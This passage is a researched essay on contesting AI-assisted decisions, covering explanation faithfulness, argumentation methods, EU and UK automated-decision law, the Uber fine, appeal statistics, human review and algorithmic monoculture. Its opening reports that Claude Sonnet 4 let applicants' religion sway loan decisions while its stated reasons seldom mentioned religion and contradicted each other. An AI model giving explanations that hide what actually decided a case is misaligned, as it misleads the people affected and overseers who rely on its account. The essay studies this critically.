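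In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application stated that they belonged to a minority religion. Its stated reasons included religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. In one pair of applications, its stated reason for refusing one was that the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern, but its stated reason for approving the other was that good credit outweighed the same ratio. An applicant who read the refusal would have prepared an argument about debt rather than religion.

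An effect of 3.7 points is small, so the financial details presumably decided most applications. Still, over 100,000 applications, an effect of that size would amount to about 3,700 decisions. The models in the study are well behind those that institutions can now buy, so newer models need their own tests.

Models are not very good at producing counterfactuals for their own decisions either. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to classify a text, edit it just enough to change their own answer, and then classify the edited version. Larger models succeeded in changing their answer more often, by 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. When the researchers had models identify their main reasons first, the edits looked more like human reasoning but were less faithful. An institution that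 chose explanations by how sensible they sounded could therefore end up with less faithful ones.

A model can also give a true but useless answer, such as telling the borrower that she would have qualified with an income of a million. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tend to produce counterfactuals that are either trivial, like this one, or misleading.

However, a model's explanations do contain real information about how it will behave. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether they helped other models predict what the model would do in related cases. They helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. It also found that above a modest level of ability, larger models were not clearly better. Models that reason at length before answering tend to be more faithful than others,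 but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that even they are not entirely faithful.

Unfaithful reasons can still help a challenger if they are specific enough to check. Rastogi prompted small models to choose between candidates, such as films that might answer a question, and to identify what was missing from the profile of a rejected candidate. About 32% of the specific claims were false, because the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. Adding a fact that really was missing sometimes changed the model's choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but this result was not consistent across three sets of tests. If a lender rejects an application with a model-generated explanation that proof of address is missing, and the proof is in the file, the applicant has an easy argument for a review. Correcting the mistake may not change the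 decision, so the lender should rerun the decision as well as rewrite the explanation.

An explanation can help predict a model's behavior on average and still omit the factor that decided one person's case. Institutions therefore shouldn't treat a model's own account as an adequate statement of reasons. They could state the facts and criteria they relied on, and rerun the model with those facts changed to check that the result changes.

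### Designing for staff and for applicants

Some proposals to make AI contestable are mainly for people who work with it. Lyons and colleagues distinguish "designing for contestability", which helps expert users question and correct a system, from "designing for contestation", which helps decision subjects appeal. A loan officer might need a screen that shows how uncertain a score is and lets her correct it. The applicant might never use the system, but she needs notice, reasons and somewhere to send her evidence.

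A system's users can also be the people it evaluates. Lyons and colleagues describe a system that evaluated psychotherapists' work and had those therapists as its expert users. Usually the two groups are separate, and something that helps staff may give applicants no new power. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people recruited online each made parole decisions under three conditions, in varying order: unaided, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation about fairness. The researchers found that the explanations made decisions fairer. That could benefit prisoners, but the study did not test whether a prisoner could use the explanation to contest a refusal.

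Alfrink and colleagues try to cover both groups. They define contestable AI as open to human intervention throughout its life, with an established procedure connecting decision subjects to the people in control. Their framework has five system features and six development practices, which they assign to different people and stages. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the practices as including safeguards built in from the start, user feedback, quality assurance, risk reduction and outside oversight. Under these practices, the lender would ask before launch whether a penalty for employment gaps is justified, and check afterwards whether successful appeals keep involving the same rule.

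This usefully corrects the habit of adding a complaints form at the end, but Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had validated the framework and that it gave designers few examples to follow. They applied it to Amsterdam's camera cars by making a video of an imagined contestable version, which they discussed with 17 city officials who work with AI. The officials raised concerns about who takes part in public consultations, how the system would fit with existing democratic practices, and whether the city had enough capacity to develop and run AI responsibly. Their views about these obstacles are informed, but the study did not measure whether the design helped motorists overturn fines.

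### Decisions made of arguments

Computational argumentation represents the decision itself as a set of arguments that support or attack one another, and uses a formal procedure to work out which conclusion they favor. Leofante and colleagues think this suits contestability because a challenger can attack a particular step. In their example, a lender treats people as continuously employed only if they have had no career breaks, and refuses loans to everyone else. An applicant who took parental leave can object to that definition, which gives her a stronger challenge than if she knew only that "career breaks" counted against her.

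Some versions give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. Suppose "approve the loan" starts at 0.5, and the lender approves anything that ends at 0.5 or more. "She has a steady income" supports approval with strength 0.6, and "she has a gap in employment" attacks it with strength 0.8. In one of the methods that Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, describe, the attack outweighs the support by 0.2, which removes that fraction of the starting value:

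0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the lender refuses.

The applicant now adds the argument that the gap was parental leave, which attacks the argument about the gap with strength 0.9. Its strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. The support now outweighs the attack by 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52, which moves the conclusion that fraction of the way from 0.5 to 1:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.76, so the lender approves.

Everyone can see which argument changed the result, and the lender could apply the same correction to other parents. Yin and colleagues also developed an algorithm that finds the changes in weight that would produce a desired result. In the original case, reducing the weight of the employment gap from 1 to 0.75 would bring the conclusion to exactly 0.5. Like a counterfactual explanation, the algorithm shows how to change the result but not whether it *should* change. This limitation matters more for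 a loan than for a film recommendation, where users are entitled to set their own weights. Yin and colleagues tested the algorithm only on artificial examples.

Someone also has to supply the arguments and their strengths. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that a language model could propose the arguments while separate software determines which ones stand. Because the arguments would produce the decision, the model couldn't invent a justification afterwards. But if the model also chose the strengths, an unmentioned preference like those Arcuschin and colleagues found could affect the figure of 0.8, and the applicant couldn't tell. Leofante and colleagues concede that complete systems of this kind still need considerable engineering. For now, argumentation seems most promising where an institution already has written criteria, as benefits agencies do.

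### Gaming, privacy, secrecy and delay

Explaining a system in detail can help people game it. If the borrower learns that closing an unused credit card would add 15 points, she can close it without becoming any more likely to repay. Huang and Grote note that privileged people are better placed to use such information, so disclosure could increase inequality. This is a stronger objection to publishing the whole scoring formula than to showing people their own records, because someone who wants to correct an income figure has to prove the correct one.

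Letting people query the model also creates a privacy problem, because an outsider with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. Known protections work only if the institution limits the number of questions, which also limits what an honest applicant can learn. Huang and Grote would set the limit according to the stakes, so a person facing the loss of a home might be allowed to ask more questions than someone disputing a parking fine.

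Companies may also want to protect trade secrets. The school district in Houston, Texas, used a statistical system called EVAAS to evaluate teachers and ended some of their contracts partly on that basis. The company behind EVAAS refused to release its code or methods. Twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that this left them unable to challenge the decisions meaningfully. An institution could reduce the conflict between secrecy and contestability by letting an independent expert examine the system in confidence, but its contract with the supplier would need to provide for this before any dispute began. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that if a decision maker cannot give people enough information to contest its decisions, it perhaps should not automate them.

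All of this also takes time. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020) point out in *Fair and Responsible AI* that people tend to regard slow and expensive procedures as less fair. A warning letter before every refusal would delay many applicants who had nothing to correct. Some safeguards are much quicker. If the lender had displayed the recorded income of 31,000 on the application form and asked the borrower to confirm it, she could have corrected it in less than a minute, before the system scored her.

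## Appeals and human review

When nobody catches an error before a decision takes effect, the person harmed has to appeal. Suppose a ride-hailing company's software wrongly flags a driver for faking trips and closes his account. He cannot earn anything through the company until someone reopens the account.

### The steps of an appeal

Like the loan applicant, the driver first needs a notice saying what the company decided, that software decided it, and that he can object. The trade news site PPC Land reports that nearly two in five people in a survey by the Dutch data protection authority did not know they could have a person step in after an automated decision.

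He then has to file his appeal with a body that has the power to hear it. Lyons and colleagues explain that in Australia a person needs "standing", for instance because the decision affected them, and that the administrative tribunal can review a decision only if legislation gives it that power. If no statute mentions a decision, there may be no tribunal that can review it.

While a driver appeals the closure of his account, the company can keep it closed or reopen it. If he earns 700 a week and the review takes six weeks, keeping it closed costs him 4,200 even if he wins, and he may give up before then. If he was faking trips, reopening it lets him carry on. A sensible rule would probably weigh the possible harm on each side, so that an accusation of assault closes an account at once but a suspicious detour does not.

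Reviews also differ in what the reviewer may consider. In a merits review, the reviewer looks at the facts, law and policy to judge whether the decision was right. In a judicial review, a judge considers only whether the decision maker acted lawfully. Australian claimants usually start with a merits review inside the agency that refused them, and can later go to an outside body. Lyons and colleagues ask whether a review by algorithm would just repeat the original decision, which seems likely if it uses the same model and file.

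The remedies differ too. A merits reviewer can make a new decision, but a judge can only order the original decision maker to decide again, and that decision maker may refuse again for better reasons. For the driver, a full remedy would restore his account and compensate him for lost earnings.

Lastly, the company should look for other drivers affected by the same faulty rule. Good records make this possible, but the body that hears one driver's appeal often has no power to order a search.

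### What Article 22 covers

In the European Union, the driver's main protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the article applies when a decision about a person is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal effects or affects the person to a similarly significant degree. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

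An institution may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on an authorizing law, that law sets the safeguards, so someone refused a benefit by an agency could have weaker rights than someone refused a loan by a bank.

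Most disputes over Article 22 are about the word "solely". European data protection authorities said in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token review, so a bank cannot escape the article by having an employee approve every score. Courts have enforced this. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber deactivated after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of the four, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

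The EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA could say that it only calculated scores, and the lender could say that a person had made the decision, although that person knew little about how SCHUFA had reached the score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling should help many people whose cases an official formally decides. It leaves open how much weight a score must carry, for instance when a recruiter reads both a ranking and the applicants' CVs. An applicant seems to have a stronger claim if the software ranked her so low that the recruiter never opened her file.

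In February 2025, the court ruled in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* that a credit agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in an automated credit check. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about 10 euros a month after the check. The agency does not have to hand over its algorithm. It might satisfy the law by saying how different data would have changed the result, but such an explanation can leave out the fact a challenger needs. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must put the claim before an authority or court, which weighs it against the customer's rights.

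Even with these rulings, Article 22 does not cover a decision in which a person plays a real part, however bad the AI system's advice. This gives institutions an incentive to add a human reviewer just to avoid Article 22. If a bank has an employee confirm each refusal and can persuade a court that she did more than approve scores, the applicant loses the Article 22 rights to contest the decision and to obtain human intervention. The bank holds much of the evidence about what she did, such as how long she spent on each file.

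### Proposed changes and newer laws

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, but the article was still unamended in December 2026. PPC Land describes the proposed version as a set of conditions under which institutions may automate decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

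In practice, the proposal would change when automation counts as "necessary" for a contract. At present, a company's claim that it had to automate can be weakened if a human could decide equally well. Under the proposal, that would not be enough to show that automation was unnecessary. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, described by Turki, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to the four drivers' case. They concluded that Uber would have had a stronger defense, since it could have called automated fraud detection necessary even if a person could have done the job.

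Governments have disagreed about the package's change to Article 22. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the first compromise draft by the Council, which represents the member states, dropped it. A May 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), appears to bring part of it back. It keeps the wording of a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but adds that a company may automate a decision it needs for a contract even if a human could make it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the Parliament should settle its position in February, after which the two must negotiate.

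The package could also restrict people's right to ask any organization for the personal data it holds about them, which could matter more for appeals. Six other Uber drivers used this right to obtain information about how the company's algorithms affected their work. According to Turki, the Commission's proposal could let an employer refuse such a request if the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The Council's May draft seems narrower and emphasizes requests that the organization can show to be abusive. If employers could refuse whenever a dispute was likely, a driver would struggle to prove that a review was token, because the company holds the evidence.

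Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an institution makes on the basis of the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit and public benefits. The decision does not have to be based "solely" on that output, so the article also applies when an official reads a risk score and then decides. An affected person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, but Article 86 gives no right to have anyone reconsider the decision.

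It is also unclear when people can start using the right in Article 86. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for obligations on systems in the categories that Article 86 covers. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records a provisional agreement on the amendments in May 2026 and a Parliament vote in June. Article 86 and those obligations are in separate chapters, so a claimant could argue that the right already applies. An institution could reply that the right has little to apply to until the high-risk rules take effect.

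The United Kingdom made it easier to automate decisions when its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organizations may now generally make significant automated decisions without needing a contract, consent or a special law, except when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. As in the EU, these safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved. Under the act, organizations judging whether this is so must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers may specify what counts as meaningful involvement.

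| Law | Does it cover a decision that a person formally makes? | What can the person demand? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Only if the person's part was a token one, or the decision drew strongly on an automated score | Human intervention, a chance to comment, and a way to contest (if the institution relies on a contract or consent) |
| AI Act Article 86 | Yes, if the decision was based on the output of a listed high-risk system | An explanation |
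| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Only if no human was meaningfully involved | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention, and a way to contest |

Colorado's first AI statute, passed in 2024, went further on paper. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, and it offered an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The state is now writing rules for a later statute, the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act, and published an interim draft on 6 October 2026. In a comment that Contestability published on the draft, Kerry Thornhill asks for reviewers with authority to change the decision and for rules that separate correcting a wrong fact from questioning an inference. For example, a tenant may accept that she paid late twice and still dispute the conclusion that she is a bad risk.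 The state may not adopt these proposals.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automating decisions between 2018 and 2022, the largest penalty so far for this practice. The case began with a complaint by 171 French drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, took to the French data protection authority in 2020. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

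The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), an account of the case by the French authority CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

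In Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. It also calls the fine disproportionate, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

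The two sides therefore disagree about whether a person decided on the permanent deactivations, and Uber's records may settle this. Uber's main point about the temporary suspensions seems to be that they were short, so a court may have to decide how many days without income make a decision "significant". The figure of 126 is of limited use because it covers only one year and leaves out everyone the software suspended over suspected fraud.

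The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover rather than the number of drivers. PPC Land calculates the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, below the legal maximum of 4%. A fine based on what 126 drivers had lost would have been far too small to deter a company this size. But the drivers receive none of the money. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation, at least four years after the events. The fine may also shrink. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in fines announced under the GDPR.

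### When most appeals succeed and most errors remain

Most people can't expect a regulator to spend years on their complaint, so they have only the ordinary appeals process. Institutions often report how many of these appeals succeed. Suppose an institution refuses 100,000 applications, and 10,000 of the refusals are wrong. If 5% of those 10,000 people appeal and 80% of them win, the process corrects 400 errors. The institution can say that 80% of these appeals succeed, although it has corrected only 4% of its errors and 9,600 people still have the wrong decision.

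The success rate also depends on who else appeals. If 500 people whom the institution rightly refused also appeal and all lose, the success rate falls to 40%, even though the institution has still corrected 400 errors. So the success rate alone is not enough to judge whether the process works well.

| Change to the process | Errors corrected | Share of the 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 4% |
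| Every justified appeal wins | 500 | 5% |
| 20% of wrongly refused people appeal | 1,600 | 16% |
| The institution finds one fault behind half of the errors and fixes all of those cases | 5,200 | 52% |

Perfect reviewers would help only 100 more people. Getting more people to appeal would help many more, and correcting similar cases would help the most. In the last row, the institution corrects 5,000 cases itself, and ordinary appeals correct 200 of the other 5,000. Few institutions will have one fault that causes half of their errors, but automated systems repeat mistakes exactly, so shared faults are more likely than among a hundred caseworkers with different habits.

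A similar pattern appears in Medicare Advantage, the government-funded private insurance plans that cover many older Americans. These insurers often require patients to get approval before treatment. KFF, a health research organization, analyzed their decisions in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

| Year | Requests refused, fully or partly | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded, fully or partly | Share of all refusals overturned |
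|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.2 million (6.4%) | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% |
| 2024 | 4.1 million (7.7%) | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |

About 3.7 million of the refusals from 2024 therefore stood. Most of them may have been right. The US health department's inspector general examined a sample of refusals from June 2019 and judged in a 2022 report that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate still held in 2024, about 530,000 refusals were wrong, and insurers reversed about 380,000 refusals on appeal. At best, appeals corrected roughly 70% of the errors. The real share is probably lower, by an amount that can't be calculated from the available figures. Some patients win after sending documents that were missing from the original request, so the refusal may have been correct when the insurer made it.

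Not all of these refusals were automated, and the published totals do not separate cases by how much software contributed. Federal rules require a physician or other qualified professional to review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. A 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs alleged a 90% error rate, on the grounds that more than 90% of the patients who appealed had won. By their own account, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the program was wrong about the rest. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

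In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its own refusal to cover treatment on appeal must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, so the patient doesn't have to file a second appeal. Other systems could copy this rule. Software that helps people write appeals could also raise the number who file, provided that institutions can handle the additional appeals.

### Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

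A right to human review offers little protection if the reviewer usually defers to the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions presented as an AI system's, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so even they misclassified more than half of the images on which they needed to disagree with the suggestion.

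Staff did better at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused software to show some incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that call screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, which gave them independent reasons to doubt the score, whereas the radiologists had only the image. The two jobs are very different, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that reviewers need information that the AI system did not filter for them.

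People may defer to human advice as much as to a machine's. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports experiments in the Netherlands, some with civil servants, in which participants did not generally follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. If reviewers behave the same way, replacing the AI system's output with a senior colleague's note would not make them much less likely to defer.

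*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. AI systems have improved a great deal since those experiments, so on many tasks a person who checks every decision may now do more harm than good.

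Suppose an AI system decides 100,000 cases and gets 99% right. If reviewers catch half of its errors but wrongly change 2% of its correct decisions, they catch 500 errors and introduce 1,980 new ones.

- If they review everything, they correct 500 errors and create 1,980 new ones.
- If they review only 1,000 appeals, half of them justified, they correct 250 errors and create 10.

The same reviewers who are harmful when they routinely approve decisions are useful when they hear appeals. Appeals focus reviewers on decisions that are more likely to be wrong, and usually include the claimant's own evidence, which should help them catch a larger share of errors. This seems a good reason to treat appeals separately from routine human approval, although the laws above use "human intervention" for both.

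Reviewers also need time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of software that flagged them. Cigna disputed the account. Under the Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025, as described by PPC Land, human assessors must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use that authority when a case warrants it. That is a better test than whether a person was present. An institution could check it by adding files with known errors to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch.

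### Can human review make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that people cannot do what most of these policies expect, citing evidence that they fail to judge an algorithm's accuracy and can add their own biases. He also argues that the policies make governments more willing to use flawed systems, because everyone can assume that somebody will catch the mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency and its supplier can blame the caseworker who approved the decision.

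Green proposes reversing the order, so that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The first part of Green's argument has good support, though the hotline study shows that failure isn't inevitable. The second part is harder to test, since nobody can observe which systems governments would have dropped if they couldn't promise human oversight. But European and British law provides an example that supports it. The specific rules on automated decisions no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved, so a reviewer who looks diligent but catches nothing could take a system outside those rules without changing its results.

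Green's argument should not count against a claimant who wants a person to look at her payslips. He mainly targets policies that put a person beside the algorithm for each decision. Removing appeals would not make agencies choose better systems, and it would leave the people those systems harm without recourse. His proposal to demand evidence first would improve appeals too. An agency could be required to estimate, from a random sample of its refusals, how many are wrong and what share of those its appeals process corrects.

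### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, overwhelmed an appeals system without AI. The welfare agency divided people's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with the income they had reported while claiming benefits.

For example, a woman might earn $1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13. The calculation would give her an income of $13,000 ÷ 26 = $500 for every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden $500 a fortnight while claiming. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100 a fortnight, the agency would conclude that it had overpaid her by (500 − 100) × 0.5 = $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in all, even though she owed nothing.

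Staff had previously checked such discrepancies, for example by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they did not reply or could not find the payslips, the agency could treat the average as their income. When approving a settlement in 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

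Some of them appealed and won. In early 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, began ruling that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal his decisions to the tribunal's higher level, which, unlike Carney's, published its rulings. The agency accepted each loss and went on sending the same demands to everyone else. Carney's term ended later that year, and the government did not renew it.

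In Pettit's terms, the claimants who won had interventional control, but their victories did not inhibit the agency. When it lost, it gave up only one debt, which it had no right to collect. It could also avoid a court ruling by conceding before judgment. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in 2019, the agency recalculated her debt to zero before a judge could decide whether averaging was lawful. In November 2019 the government conceded in another case, Deanna Amato's, that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averaging alone.

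Better explanations might have helped individual claimants, since anyone with a payslip could follow the arithmetic. They would not have stopped the scheme, because the agency already had rulings explaining what was wrong but no duty to act on them. A government could require any agency that loses on a point of law to decide within perhaps 60 days whether to appeal or apply the ruling to all similar cases, and to publish the ruling either way. Under such a rule, Carney's first decisions would have forced the agency to address the legal problem more than two years before Amato's case did.

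## The option to leave

A bank's customers can go to another bank, and a driver who dislikes how one ride-hailing company treats him may be able to work for another. The people who received Robodebt demands could not claim their benefits from another agency. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and asked when each makes a failing organization improve.

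Customers can leave a bank without persuading anyone that it treated them badly. If enough of them close their accounts, the bank loses money whether or not it agrees. The ability to leave also makes complaints more credible. Taylor's *Republicanism and Markets* gives the example of no-fault divorce, which Western countries introduced in the 1960s and 1970s. A husband who knows that his wife can leave is more likely to listen to her, so she has more reason to speak up.

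But exit can also remove the people who complain most effectively. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed poor even though trucks competed with it. The customers who cared most about the service switched to trucks, and public money covered the lost revenue. Something similar could happen at a bank whose AI system mishandles 1,000 disputed payments a year. Suppose only 50 of the affected customers know how to take a complaint to a regulator. If those 50 move to another bank, the first bank loses only 5% of the affected accounts but nearly all the complaints that might have made it fix the system.

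Hirschman at first treated complaining as a burden and leaving as generally free of one. In a later article, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he discussed situations in which this comparison underrates complaining, for example because people can find speaking up rewarding in itself. Leaving is also a burden for many people who face AI-mediated decisions.

### Dependence and the cost of leaving

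Republicans care about how hard it is to leave because it affects how much one person depends on another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Lovett's early work held that someone who can easily find an equally good job probably depends too little on her employer for him to dominate her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds that one can make a master less of a master by curbing his arbitrary power or by making his subjects less dependent on him. Letting people appeal decisions does the first, and making it easier for them to leave does the second.

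The driver in the earlier example earns 700 a week. If another company would pay him 650, his present company can make his terms worse by about 50 a week before he gains by leaving. If his best alternative pays 300, his present company can make them worse by about 400. Maas similarly argues that loan applicants are less dominated when they have several banks to choose from.

Workers may be able to leave any one employer without being able to leave them all. Nineteenth-century labor republicans objected that workers who owned no land or tools had to find some master, even if they could choose which one. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* argues that having reasonable alternatives is not enough to escape this kind of dependence. The economist Yanis Varoufakis describes warehouse and delivery workers who get their workloads and penalties from algorithms and typically cannot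 contest them. If every warehouse in a region bought the same management software, a worker who quit one for another would still get workloads and penalties in much the same way.

Before the driver can make real use of his right to leave, several things have to be true:

- Another company has to operate in his city and be willing to take him.
- He has to know about it and be able to compare the pay, which is difficult if software sets a different rate for each trip.
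- He has to be able to afford the move, including any weeks without income.
- He has to be able to take his data and reputation with him. A 4.9 rating from 8,000 trips is worth little if he starts at the new company with no rating at all.
- Nobody may punish him for leaving. Taylor recalls that nineteenth-century employers could jointly blacklist a worker, and that Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe more recently colluded not to solicit one another's employees.

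Meeting only some of these conditions can make matters worse. Taylor points out that if people have a formal right to leave but no help with the cost, the best-off go first and those who remain have a weaker voice. Taylor would therefore have the state pay for exit, through relocation vouchers, education and a basic income, and break up employers' cartels.

### Ten lenders, one model

Suppose ten lenders each reject 20% of applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10 million. If all ten use the same model with the same data and threshold, each still rejects 20% of applicants, but they all reject the same people, so the chance rises to 1 in 5.

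Lenders' decisions should not be completely independent, because every lender should reject someone who plainly cannot repay. Suppose that ten lenders each correctly reject the 15% of applicants who cannot repay and mistakenly reject another 5% of applicants. If they made their mistakes independently, practically no creditworthy person among 100,000 applicants would be left without a loan, but if they shared a model, all ten would reject the same 5,000 creditworthy people.

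Researchers call this "algorithmic monoculture", which Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their result, a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. An employer who reads applications herself may notice a good candidate the algorithm missed, but nobody will if every employer relies on the same algorithm.

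Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that one company's arbitrary decision is not usually a moral concern, but that arbitrarily shutting someone out of a wide range of opportunities is. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues extended the worry to systems that share only some of their components. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), they argued that a shared base model spreads its biases to everything developers build on it.

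*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) provides some evidence from real hiring. It found that when employers depended on one vendor's algorithm, more applicants were rejected everywhere they applied than if the employers had decided independently. In the largest earlier study of first-round screening by US employers, the share of applicants rejected by every employer was about what independent decisions would produce.

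Buying from different vendors helps only partly, because their models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which is a problem because institutions want to buy accurate models.

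Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real résumés, in which up to 20 firms each interview their top 25% of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. If all the firms used one model's ranking, 75% would get none. When the firms used a varied set of models, about 20% got none, and some of those were presumably unsuitable for the job.

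In another of their simulations, when firms chose at random, applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to get a job as those who sent one. When all the firms used the same model, they were only about twice as likely. The smaller gap is fairer to people who can manage only a few applications, but it also means a rejected applicant gains less by applying elsewhere.

Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg have argued that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because firms still fill the same number of jobs and the people the model favors can pick their favorite of several offers. The simulation by Kim and colleagues supported this for applicants who found jobs. The argument seems weaker for loans and insurance, where refusing one person does not usually free a place for somebody else.

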